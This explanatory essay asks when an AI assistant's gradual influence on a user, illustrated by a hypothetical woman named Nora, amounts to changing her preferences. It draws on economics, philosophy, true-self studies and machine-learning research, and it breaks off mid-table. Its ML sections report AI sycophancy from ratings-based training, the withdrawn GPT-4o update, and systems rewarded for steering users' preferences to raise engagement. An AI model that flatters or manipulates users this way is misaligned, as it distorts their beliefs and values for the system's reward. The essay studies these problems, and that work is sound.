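# When an AI Assistant's Gradual Influence Counts as Changing the User

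## How an assistant can change what its user wants

Many people consult an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude every day, and some ask it what to do about jobs, money and relationships. Over months, such a person may come to want, believe or value different things. Much of this change is ordinary, since people change their minds all the time and advice that never changed anything would be useless. It is hard to say when a change is no longer ordinary persuasion or habit but something the assistant, or the company behind it, has done to the person without asking. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly separately.

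### One year, told three ways

Nora, a hypothetical user, asks an assistant for advice every day for a year. In January she puts her friends before her career. She turns down weekend work to see them and thinks those are the right priorities. By December she puts her career first. She cancels dinners to finish projects and thinks she was a little unserious in January. This change could have happened in three different ways.

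In the evidence version, the assistant gave Nora facts she did not have. It worked through her rent and savings and found pay data for her profession, along with good evidence that people in her field who have not reached a senior post by their mid-thirties seldom do later. She checked several of the figures, found them sound, and changed her mind.

In the habit version, which involved no argument, Nora opened the assistant each morning to plan her day. It was good at work tasks, so she gave it those, and planning the day gradually came to mean planning work. She saw friends in whatever time was left. After some months she noticed that she minded this less than she would have expected.

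In the ratings version, the developer had trained the assistant to produce replies that users rate highly. Users gave high ratings to praise for ambition, so training made such praise more frequent. Nora got warm replies when she mentioned a promotion and merely polite ones when she mentioned a birthday party. Nobody at the company had thought about her friends or wanted her to care less about them.

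Whether any of the three versions counts as changing Nora without her consent could depend on what changed in her, how far she ended up from where she would have been without the assistant, whether she approves on reflection, how the change came about, or what the system gained from it. The outcome alone can't settle the question, because her conduct in December is the same in all three. Nor can the fact that she signed up, since in every version she agreed only to receive advice and nobody asked whether she would accept a reordering of her life.

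Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of one million sampled conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, were requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 26% were about careers and 12% were about relationships. The researchers add that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Experiments can test for such changes. In one, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the effects persisted.

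### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as Nora's belief that promotions get rarer after thirty-five. A preference is a person's ranking of some options over others, whether stated or shown in their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as a person's comparative evaluations, which distinguishes them from matters of fact and from claims that one thing simply is better than another. A value is a lasting principle that guides a person's judgments across many situations. If Nora values loyalty, that will show in how she treats her colleagues, her brother and her friends.

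People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has one. Meta-preferences can also be about how a preference changes. Nora might be happy to become more ambitious but still object if it happened because a program flattered her.

With these terms, we can begin to distinguish the evidence version from the other two. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes derived preferences from fundamental ones. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets is indifferent until she learns that the left one has won, and then she wants the left one. Her preference for the left ticket is new, but she derived it from something she had wanted all along, a winning ticket.

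Nora's case can work the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she most wants to live near her friends in ten years, which is worth 10 points to her. Free evenings with them now are worth 3 points, and the satisfactions of work are worth 1. In January she thinks she has a 90% chance of being able to afford the city however she lives. After seeing the assistant's figures, she thinks the chance is 30% if she puts friends first and 80% if she puts work first. The score for each way of living is 10 points times the chance that she can afford the city, plus the points it gives her now.

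| | Friends first | Work first |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12 | 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 |
| December, evidence version | 0.3 × 10 + 3 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 |
| December, habit or ratings version | 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 | 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12 |

In the evidence version, her ranking reverses but the points stay the same. She works more partly for the sake of her friends. In the other two versions, her beliefs about the city stay the same, but the points change because she has come to care less about evenings with friends and more about work.

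This difference explains why the evidence version seems the least troubling. It doesn't explain why many people would object to one of the habit and ratings versions but not the other, since those two share a row of the table.

### Too wide and too narrow

Teachers, friends and most good books influence what a person wants, so influence alone is too broad a test for whether an assistant has modified its user. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) calls influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable" and cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If that is right, even an assistant that offered no opinions and only carried out Nora's instructions would have some influence on what she wants, because acting on a choice strengthens the preference for it.

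If a developer built an assistant to hold Nora to her January ranking, it would still influence her, because repeatedly reminding her of what she wanted in January would favour that ranking. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system which anchors users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow.

Objecting only when the assistant deceived Nora would be too narrow. That rule catches lies and invented statistics, but it could miss the ratings version, in which every compliment may have been true. Nora's work was good and the replies reflected it. If something went wrong, it was that the assistant responded much more warmly to one half of her life than to the other.

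Concealment may not be essential to manipulation either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) agrees with philosophers who think a person can be manipulated while knowing that it is happening and how it works. Other philosophers insist that manipulation must be hidden. The paper also suggests that manipulation means an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences. By that definition, the ratings version might not be manipulation, since nobody set out to change Nora. Either "deliberate" has to be read broadly enough to cover a training process, or a change can wrong a person without being manipulation.

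### What training on ratings does

The ratings version depends on how developers train assistants, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals score each one, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgments.

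The human judgments used to train assistants usually concern a single exchange. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests that training on them may select for immediate gratification over longer-term wellbeing. If Nora gives a reply a thumbs-up in March, that shows she liked it then, but not whether she would like how a year of such replies changed her.

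OpenAI's experience shows that even a small change in training signals can matter. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training had included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it, but it was markedly more sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward signal, had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

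Meta has deliberately trained its assistant on users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can leave on the chatbot's replies, which about one message in a thousand receives. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart, then trained versions of the assistant using that prediction alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. Too much weight on hearts could also lead the model to close conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" because such lines attract hearts.

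Han and colleagues said they chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with continued use. New users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's wants had changed, but it does establish the part of Nora's story that concerns the assistant, which is that rewarding an assistant for approval changes the tone of its replies.

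That tone is less certain to amount to flattery than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments between pairs of replies. In the collection where the preference for agreement was strongest, people chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Where it was weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often largest where agreement was the right response anyway.

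Raters' preference for validation also depended on who they were. On moral and interpersonal claims that the study's grader classed as invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, leaned towards the more validating reply by 23 percentage points. Paid or recruited raters are a different group, and those in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries for their diverse values, leaned slightly the other way. So the ratings version is right only if the raters whose scores counted gave high scores to praise for ambition in particular, which doesn't follow from a general human liking for praise.

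### Memory, and what feeds learn from clicks

Training shapes an assistant for everyone, while memory lets it adapt to a particular user such as Nora. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can draw on past chats and on saved memories, which are details that a user asked it to keep or that it kept as useful context. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, the feature began in April 2024 with specific facts that users asked the system to remember, extended to all past chats a year later, and now updates its memories automatically. These memories then influence new advice. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* gives the example of a Singapore itinerary with spots for street photography, for a user who had once talked about cameras. This is convenient, but for Nora it might mean a holiday plan that includes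 a networking event.

Memory can also make an assistant more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, about 90 queries each, then had several models give personal advice with and without that background. Adding a summary of the user, like those a memory feature stores, raised overly affirming answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

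Both studies measured how the assistant shifted towards the user's views, but not whether the user changed. In January, an assistant that leaned towards Nora's views would have told her she was right to put her friends first. Such agreement probably strengthens whatever leaning a person already has, so it would push Nora towards work only once she had begun to lean that way for some other reason.

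Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or posts a person sees, raised the same worries earlier and in a simpler form. A recommender records what each person clicks, watches or buys, estimates how likely that person is to engage with each item, and puts the likeliest items at the top. Many fill gaps in the record with the choices of people with similar histories. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) calls engagement a crude proxy for an item's usefulness to the user, which platforms rarely have data on. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks in high-volume feeds mostly reflect fast emotional reactions, so the system learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

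The recommender then creates a feedback loop. What it shows affects what people click, what they click affects what they come to like, and their changed tastes appear in the next round of data as if they had been there from the start. This happens without anyone arguing with the viewer, and in that respect the habit version of Nora's year is more like a feed than a conversation.

### Where the question came from

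Economists studied changing tastes long before chatbots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists models of imitation from 1950 and of habit formation from 1976, among others. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in information, prices or incomes could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing without any change in preferences. In Nora's table, they would have kept the points fixed in every row and looked for a change in something else. Economists largely agreed and dropped the subject, and Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls the result a "blind spot" that hampers both explanation and policy advice.

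Harry Frankfurt in 1971 and Amartya Sen in 1977 wrote about second-order preferences, which gave later authors a way to say that a person can disown one of her own wants. Jon Elster asked in 1982 what to make of people who stop wanting what they cannot have. L. A. Paul wrote in 2014 about experiences that change people so deeply that they cannot use their present preferences to judge the result in advance.

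In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a new field, "preference science", to be applied to AI. They cited psychological research that people's behaviour shapes their preferences, which weakens a common defence of nudges and personalised feeds, that they merely influence behaviour and leave people's options open. In their causal diagram, a person's behaviour, her capabilities and the environment in which she chooses all affect her preferences, and her preferences in turn affect her behaviour. They argued that an AI system built to satisfy human preferences also changes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, later showed that training a system as if preferences were fixed can reward it for influencing them.

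The 2022 paper distinguishes preference change in general from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation. Franklin and colleagues rely heavily on "preference-change preferences", which are meta-preferences about how one's preferences form, to make these distinctions. They consider learning and deliberate work on one's own character permissible, but not induced addiction or techniques that work below awareness and leave people unable to understand why they want what they want.

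By that standard, the evidence version of Nora's year is clearly permissible. The habit version is harder to judge, because she did not notice the process while it was happening, but nobody aimed it at her and she could have reconstructed it afterwards from her calendar. The ratings version depends on what the developer rewarded and what the assistant would have written under a different reward, neither of which she could have seen. The paper requires acceptable methods to be non-manipulative, serve the person's interests and help with her own goals, but someone still has to define manipulation and decide whether her goals are the ones she had in January or the ones she had in December. The paper leaves the proposed science to determine when a change is ethically appropriate.

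## Which changes reach the person: actions, beliefs, tastes and values

Whether the year changed Nora in a way that matters depends on what in her changed. She changed very little if she cancelled a dinner because the assistant had scheduled a work call for Thursday evening. She changed more if she now finds her friends dull, and more still if she no longer thinks friends have a claim on her time.

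### Telling the layers apart

Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Practical goals concern means to an end, so they usually change when a person's beliefs about what works change. The table therefore lists beliefs instead of practical goals. It also adds single actions, which can change even when none of the person's preferences do.

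| Layer | How it might change in Nora | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | She skips dinners because the assistant fills her evenings | She goes again as soon as the evenings are free |
| Belief about facts | She thinks promotions dry up after thirty-five | She goes back to her old ranking when she learns the figure was wrong |
| Taste | She enjoys evenings with friends less | Free evenings and corrected figures make no difference, and she is bored when she does go |
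| Long-term commitment | She has resolved to run a department by forty | She works even on nights when she would enjoy dinner more, and treats a lapse as a failure |
| Value | She thinks achievement matters more than loyalty | She judges differently in matters the assistant never touched, such as her brother's decision to leave a job to nurse a friend |

Nora's choice alone can't show which layer changed. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (Rosenberg 2009) notes that tastes and expectations together determine what people choose, so one observed choice isn't enough to work out both. In the invented numbers from Nora's year, friends led by 2 points in January. By December, work led in all three versions, by 3 points in the evidence version and by 2 in the habit and ratings versions.

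Someone who sees only that she chooses work can't tell these three versions apart. Suppose she then learns that the pay data were wrong and that her chances of affording the city are equal after all. In the evidence version, friends lead by 2 again and she chooses them again, but in the other two, work still leads by 2.

However, the test can miss a change in taste when a belief has changed too. Suppose the false figures convinced her and, over the same months, she also came to like work more, so that its value to her rose from 1 point to 2. In December the false figures add 10 × 0.5 = 5 points to work, while evenings with friends are still worth 1 point more to her than work itself, so work leads by 4. Once someone corrects the figures, friends lead by 1. She goes back to her friends, and it looks as if only a belief had changed, but her preference for them is half what it was. To detect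 that, someone would have to ask how much she would give up for an evening with them, not just which she picks.

Some reversals involve no lasting change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are far off, then take the smaller one when it is close. Hunger and scarcity also shift what people choose. People can also rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them. Questionnaires given to her in January and December would therefore need the same wording, and even then the January one might have influenced her.

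Values are easiest to confuse with commitments. If Nora turns down every dinner but still drives across town at midnight when a friend is ill, she is probably as loyal as before and has only committed to a demanding plan.

### Whether tastes change at all

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes stay the same over time and hardly differ between people. If they were right, the taste row of the table would be empty. On their account, people want things like the appreciation of music, which they produce by combining concert tickets with time and skill, rather than the tickets themselves.

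The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explained this without a change of taste. Listening builds skill, which they called consumption capital, and skill makes later listening more rewarding. The cost of one unit of appreciation is

cost = w / MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the appreciation that one more hour yields, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building skill. Leave A aside and say an hour is worth $20. A beginner who gets 2 units from an hour pays $10 a unit. After some years the same person gets 5 units and pays $4, so he consumes more of it, as people do with anything that gets cheaper.

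Heroin works the opposite way, because each use reduces the euphoria that later doses yield. Suppose one dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 units after a year. Each unit now costs the user twice as much, but he wants euphoria so insistently that he cuts back only from 10 units to 8. That takes 1.6 doses instead of one, so his heroin use has risen by 60% while his euphoria has fallen by 20%, and his taste for euphoria hasn't changed. This account explains tolerance well, and it also predicts that a tax will barely reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods.

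The habit version of Nora's year fits the same pattern. A year of planned work made her better at work and left her out of practice with her friends. She no longer knows who has fallen out with whom, and many of their jokes refer to evenings she missed. She gets less out of an evening with them than she used to, so she chooses fewer such evenings, even if she wants friendship as much as before.

That redescription doesn't excuse the assistant. The lost capital was Nora's, and whatever depleted it changed something about her, whether or not an economist calls it a taste. No easy experiment would decide between the two descriptions, either. If three months of regular dinners restored her enjoyment, Stigler and Becker would say she had rebuilt her capital, and Marshall could say her taste had come back.

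Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. A critic in Mises Daily, a free-market economics publication, objects that they defined changes of taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in capital. On this view, if someone likes chocolate this year and vanilla next, the theory only gives the change of taste another name. The thesis is vulnerable to this objection as a claim about what people are like, but it still holds up as advice to look for a changed belief or skill before concluding that a taste has changed.

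The advice is useful in the ratings version. Stigler and Becker held that advertising works by making people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give them more of what they already want. Praise could work the same way. Perhaps Nora always wanted to be good at something, and a year of warm replies convinced her that she excelled at work. Someone could check by telling her that the assistant praises nearly everyone's ambition. If she then drifts back to her friends, the praise had changed only a belief about her talents, but if she keeps working as much as before, it had changed more than that belief.

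Religious conversion is harder for them to explain. They mention religion only in a footnote, as something a critic might ask about, but their method suggests two possible explanations. The convert may have acquired a belief, for instance that God will judge him, and acted on desires he already had. Or he may have acquired skill. As he learns the prayers and hymns and gets to know the congregation, he gets more from worship each year.

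Both happen, but someone who converts suddenly has had no time to build up skill, and many converts think their old life was wrong, not just less worthwhile. They would still think so if it became easy and pleasant again. To claim that the convert's tastes never changed, one would have to say that he had always wanted something like righteousness and had only now learned how to produce it. One can say that about any conversion, including one in the opposite direction.

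*Virtue Non Est Disputandum?* (Dabbs 2021) extends the method to character by treating virtue as human capital, a tool rather than a taste. This is partly right, since patience and honesty do take practice. But it leaves out the central fact about the convert, that he has changed his mind about what the tools are for.

### Wants about wants

Stigler and Becker's model also leaves out the addict who hates being one. In the model, a user who accurately foresaw the consequences of heroin and took it anyway is better off than if someone had stopped him. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts with the people the model leaves out.

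Frankfurt called a desire for a thing or an action, such as a dose of heroin, a first-order desire, and a desire about such a desire a second-order one. He was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He compared three addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to stay clean, and when she acts on the craving instead, she feels overpowered by something that isn't hers. The willing addict is content to act on the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which of her desires she acts on.

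All of them may take the same dose at the same hour and crave it equally, so the difference between them is how they respond to the craving. The unwilling addict locks the drug away, asks friends to keep her from it and is relieved when the supplier doesn't answer.

An assistant could therefore change Nora's wants at either level. Suppose the habit version left her restless at dinners, and she minds, so she deletes the app on Fridays and makes herself go. Her first-order desire has changed, but she rejects the change. If instead she is pleased to have become a person who prefers work, the change has reached her second-order desires too. She then shows no visible struggle, but that doesn't mean little has happened.

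Frankfurt's account identifies which desires a person endorses at a given time. It is less helpful for judging whether she came to endorse them in an acceptable way, because second-order desires are still desires, and flattery or repetition might change them too. Whether Nora's approval can count as consent depends on her meta-preferences and on which version of her is asked.

### When new values make a different person

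When someone's values change, people often say she is "a different person". Taken literally, this is a claim about identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote on the subject in 1971 and again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought it mostly called for an answer in degrees. People have direct psychological connections to their earlier selves. They remember what the earlier self did, carry out what she intended, and keep some of her beliefs, desires and traits. The number of these connections can vary, so a person can be more or less closely connected to who she was.

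Parfit separated this connectedness from continuity, which requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections from one day to the next. The difference matters when change is slow. Suppose Nora keeps 95% of her connections each month. Someone comparing her with last month's Nora would notice little. After a year she has 0.95¹², or about 54%, of the connections she started with, and after five years less than 5%. She is still continuous with the woman who first opened the app, but only weakly connected to her.

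One of Parfit's cases concerns values in particular. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to. He tells her that if he ever asks her to revoke it, she should think that the man who made her promise no longer exists. He thinks he might not survive the loss of his ideals, even though he expects to keep his memories.

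Ordinary people seem to share some of that intuition. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies with American participants on which mental changes people treat as most damaging to identity. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Each read one of five versions, in which Jim was unchanged afterwards, could no longer recognise objects, or had lost all his memories from before the accident, all his desires, or his moral conscience. They then rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 3.7 for Jim without his memories, and 4.8 for Jim without a conscience. The version without a conscience was the only one in which people, on average, disagreed that he was still Jim.

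In the second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated from 0% to 100% how much each pill would change a person. In the fifth, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen at age 25, forty years earlier, and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his true self.

| What changed | Transplant (1–7) | Pill (0–100%) | Old friend (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
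| Morality | 4.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | not tested | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Memory | 3.7 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 2.7 | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Among the single items, losing one's religious piety scored 52.1% and losing one's enjoyment of rock music 29.3%, so people distinguished between faith and musical taste, which Stigler and Becker's method would not do. Losing a craving for cigarettes scored 38.9% and losing the desire to quit smoking 36.4%. A follower of Frankfurt might have expected losing the desire to quit to score higher, although the question didn't say whether the smoker disowned the craving.

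Whether people would say Nora is still the same person depends a lot on how they describe her. In another of the studies, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked "loyal" in 79.7% of the pairings that included it and "ambitious" in 33.1%. Most people would probably say Nora is still Nora if the year made her more ambitious, but they would be less sure if it made her less loyal. Yet both descriptions could fit the same cancelled dinners, so it is worth checking whether she still drives across town at midnight.

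The finding has held up. FORRT's replication database entry, *The essential moral self*, lists a successful 2025 replication that also compared morality with ideology and religion. The finding also extends to real illness. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman describe research in which relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which chiefly damages moral capacities, saw a deeper change than relatives of Alzheimer's patients, whose disease chiefly damages memory.

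Still, these cases differ greatly from a year of an assistant's advice. Jim lost his conscience altogether, while an assistant is more likely to change how much weight a person gives one value over another, as some chatbot experiments on moral judgment suggest. Participants were also nearly always judging someone else. Strohminger and Nichols suspected that memories and desires might matter more when people think about themselves. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) cite later work in which people treated moral traits as defining their own selves too.

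The studies measure what people believe about identity, and Parfit would have said that such beliefs can be mistaken. They are still informative here because someone who agrees to use an assistant has some idea of which changes in herself would be drastic. On this evidence, she would consider a change in her morals much more drastic than a change in her tastes.

### The observer's own values

People's judgments about whether somebody has "really" changed may reflect their own moral views. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. Observers may therefore say that an assistant changed its user if they dislike the result, but that it helped her discover who she was if they like it.

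Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans; the originals had 130 and 201 participants. In the first, participants read about people whose behavior had changed, such as a deadbeat parent who became loving or a loving parent who became a deadbeat. For each change, they said whether it came from the person's true self, from a surface self learned from others, or from neither. Out of four changes of each kind, they credited the true self, on average, with 2.72 changes for the better, 2.14 for the worse and 1.46 neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another.

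The effect reversed in the story about a boss, where more people saw the true self in the change for the worse (233) than in the change for the better (180). But the overall tendency was clear, and *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* reports it across several cultures and among people with a low opinion of humanity.

The second experiment matters more here because it used changes that people disagree about. Some changes were in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious, and others were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change was a true self emerging that had been there all along. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. The difference came from the readers,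 since everyone had read the same stories.

Frankfurt's test may not avoid this problem, even though it depends on what the person herself rejects, because observers may not apply it even when they appear to. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, considers Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. Knobe argues that this intuition doesn't come from her wish about the craving. It more likely comes from observers' belief that heroin is bad for her.

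A case that divides observers supports him. A Christian man feels attracted to other men and believes he should resist. His second-order desire is clear, and it is the same whoever reads about him. Yet Strohminger and colleagues report that liberals tend to see his attraction as part of his true self and conservatives do not. The researchers conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, because it varies with the observer's values and no evidence could show that it doesn't exist.

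So two people could agree on every fact about Nora's year and still disagree about whether the assistant changed her. Someone who thinks ambition is healthy might say she became more fully herself, while someone who thinks friendships matter more might say the assistant made her into someone else. If a developer trained an assistant to avoid "changing" people and relied on raters to judge when it had, the assistant might avoid only the changes the raters disliked.

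This doesn't undermine the tests in the first table, because whether Nora returns to her old ranking when someone corrects the figures doesn't depend on who she is deep down. The problem arises when people also claim that a change betrayed or fulfilled her.

The obvious alternative is to base that judgment on Nora's own values rather than the observer's. Suppose that in January she had said she would turn down a promotion if it meant losing touch with her friends, and that in December she took one on those terms. The change goes against a standard she set. Observers can see this whether or not they admire ambition, because they don't have to decide whether friends are worth more than a career.

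Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, discuss evidence that observers' moral judgments also influence what they think a person values. An outsider's summary of Nora's values could therefore reintroduce the outsider's own. It would be safer to apply her standard using what she wrote and did at the time, including choices that required her to give something up.

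Nora isn't a neutral judge either. Strohminger and colleagues find that people see their own true selves as good, just as they see other people's, and by December her idea of what is good may have changed too. If it has, she will tend to see her ambition as her true self emerging. Asking her only in December would then favour whatever changes had taken place. Asking her in January avoids this, but holds her to views she might have had good reason to give up.

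Her values also won't apply to many changes. If the assistant's playlists moved her from rock to jazz, the change probably conflicts with nothing she believed in January, though she might still object to how it came about. By her own standard, it is just a change of taste, even if a friend who loves rock thinks she has lost herself.

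## How much change, and compared with what

By December, Nora ranks work above her friends, but she might have come to do so without the assistant. She is a year older, two of her friends have had babies and go out less, and her manager has announced his retirement. The assistant's effect is the difference between Nora in December and Nora as she would have been in December without it, not the difference between Nora in December and Nora in January. This effect is called the induced shift, and the course she would have taken without the assistant is the baseline.

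In the invented numbers, the habit and ratings versions moved Nora 4 points, from a 2-point lead for friends to a 2-point lead for work. If the babies alone would have cut the friends' lead to 1 point, the assistant caused 3 of those 4 points. The same comparison applies to an assistant that holds her to her January ranking. If she would have put work first by December without the assistant, her ranking is unchanged at the end of the year but well away from her baseline.

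### Influence as any difference at all

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the system receives a reward. Their version, the dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP), adds the user's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers everything in her that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same reply can be worth 100 to a user in one cognitive state and −100 to her in another.

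A policy, π, is the system's rule for choosing actions. The inaction policy, π_noop, always does nothing. Over a year the user's cognitive state follows some path, ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …), and since nobody can predict it exactly, each policy gives every possible path a probability. The paper calls the probabilities under inaction, P(ξ | π_noop), the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the user if

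P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop).

Any difference the assistant makes counts as influence. Suppose 30 in 100 people like Nora would start putting work first within a year without the assistant. The assistant influences them if 31 in 100 do so with it, or if the same 30 switch a month sooner.

The definition compares probabilities, so it can't show whether the assistant changed Nora in particular. Suppose 30 in 100 people would switch without the assistant and 60 in 100 switch with it. At most 30 of those 60 would have switched anyway, so the assistant made the difference for at least 30, but the figures don't show whether Nora is one of them.

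Almost every useful assistant influences its user by this definition. Since θ includes beliefs, a correct answer to a factual question changes it, so the evidence version of Nora's year counts, and so does a weather forecast. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning what people want can tell the two apart. Even if those methods could, the definition would still cover tutors and therapists, whose purpose is to change people. When the researchers added a ban on influence to a system's goal, doing nothing was the only acceptable behaviour in most of their examples.

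Two of those examples, which the paper gives the same numbers, show why influence can't be the same thing as wrongdoing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a system could show him some and turn him into a believer who wants more. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her into exercising, which would make her glad of the nudges.

| Cognitive state | System does nothing | System influences the person |
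|---|---|---|
| Bob sceptical, or Diana tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob a believer, or Diana energised | −100 | 100 |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least hesitate about Diana. A formula that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Bob's case is worse because of something not in the table, perhaps the truth of what he came to believe or how the system got him to believe it.

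### Changes that designers might trust

Some influences are not worth worrying about, and one approach is to set those aside. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers predict how a recommender would change its users before releasing it, then penalise changes that stray from a set they trust. The researchers called the trusted changes "safe shifts" and didn't try to define the bad ones.

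To make the prediction, the designers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences from her history, then uses them to predict what she will pick next. The designers have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, such as that people usually pick what they like, with some randomness. To test a new recommender, they have it offer a list to a simulated user, use the model to pick an item, add that pick to the history, and repeat. The model's successive estimates show how the user's preferences would change.

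The paper suggests two trusted courses. In one, the user simply keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences change as they would if she were using a recommender that chose at random, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a trusted course is

D = the sum, over all steps t, of the expected value of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ),

where xₜ is the item she picks, uₜ is her preferences under the recommender, and sₜ is the preferences she would have had on the trusted course. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences.

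Suppose Nora's feed has led her to value friends at 1 and work at 3, when on the trusted course she would have valued friends at 3 and work at 1. A post purely about work is worth 3 to her but would have been worth 1, so it adds 2 to D. A post purely about friends subtracts 2. A post about an office party, which involves both equally, is worth 4 either way, so it adds nothing even though her tastes have reversed. D therefore measures how badly her feed would suit the person she would otherwise have been, which is not quite the same as how much her values have changed.

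The researchers tested this on simulated users because nobody can directly observe real people's true preferences. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could increase engagement by moving people towards those tastes. One recommender optimised for immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. For the penalised version, they rewarded engagement equally under three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those she started with, and those she would have had with a random feed.

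| Engagement as judged by | Immediate | Long-run | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
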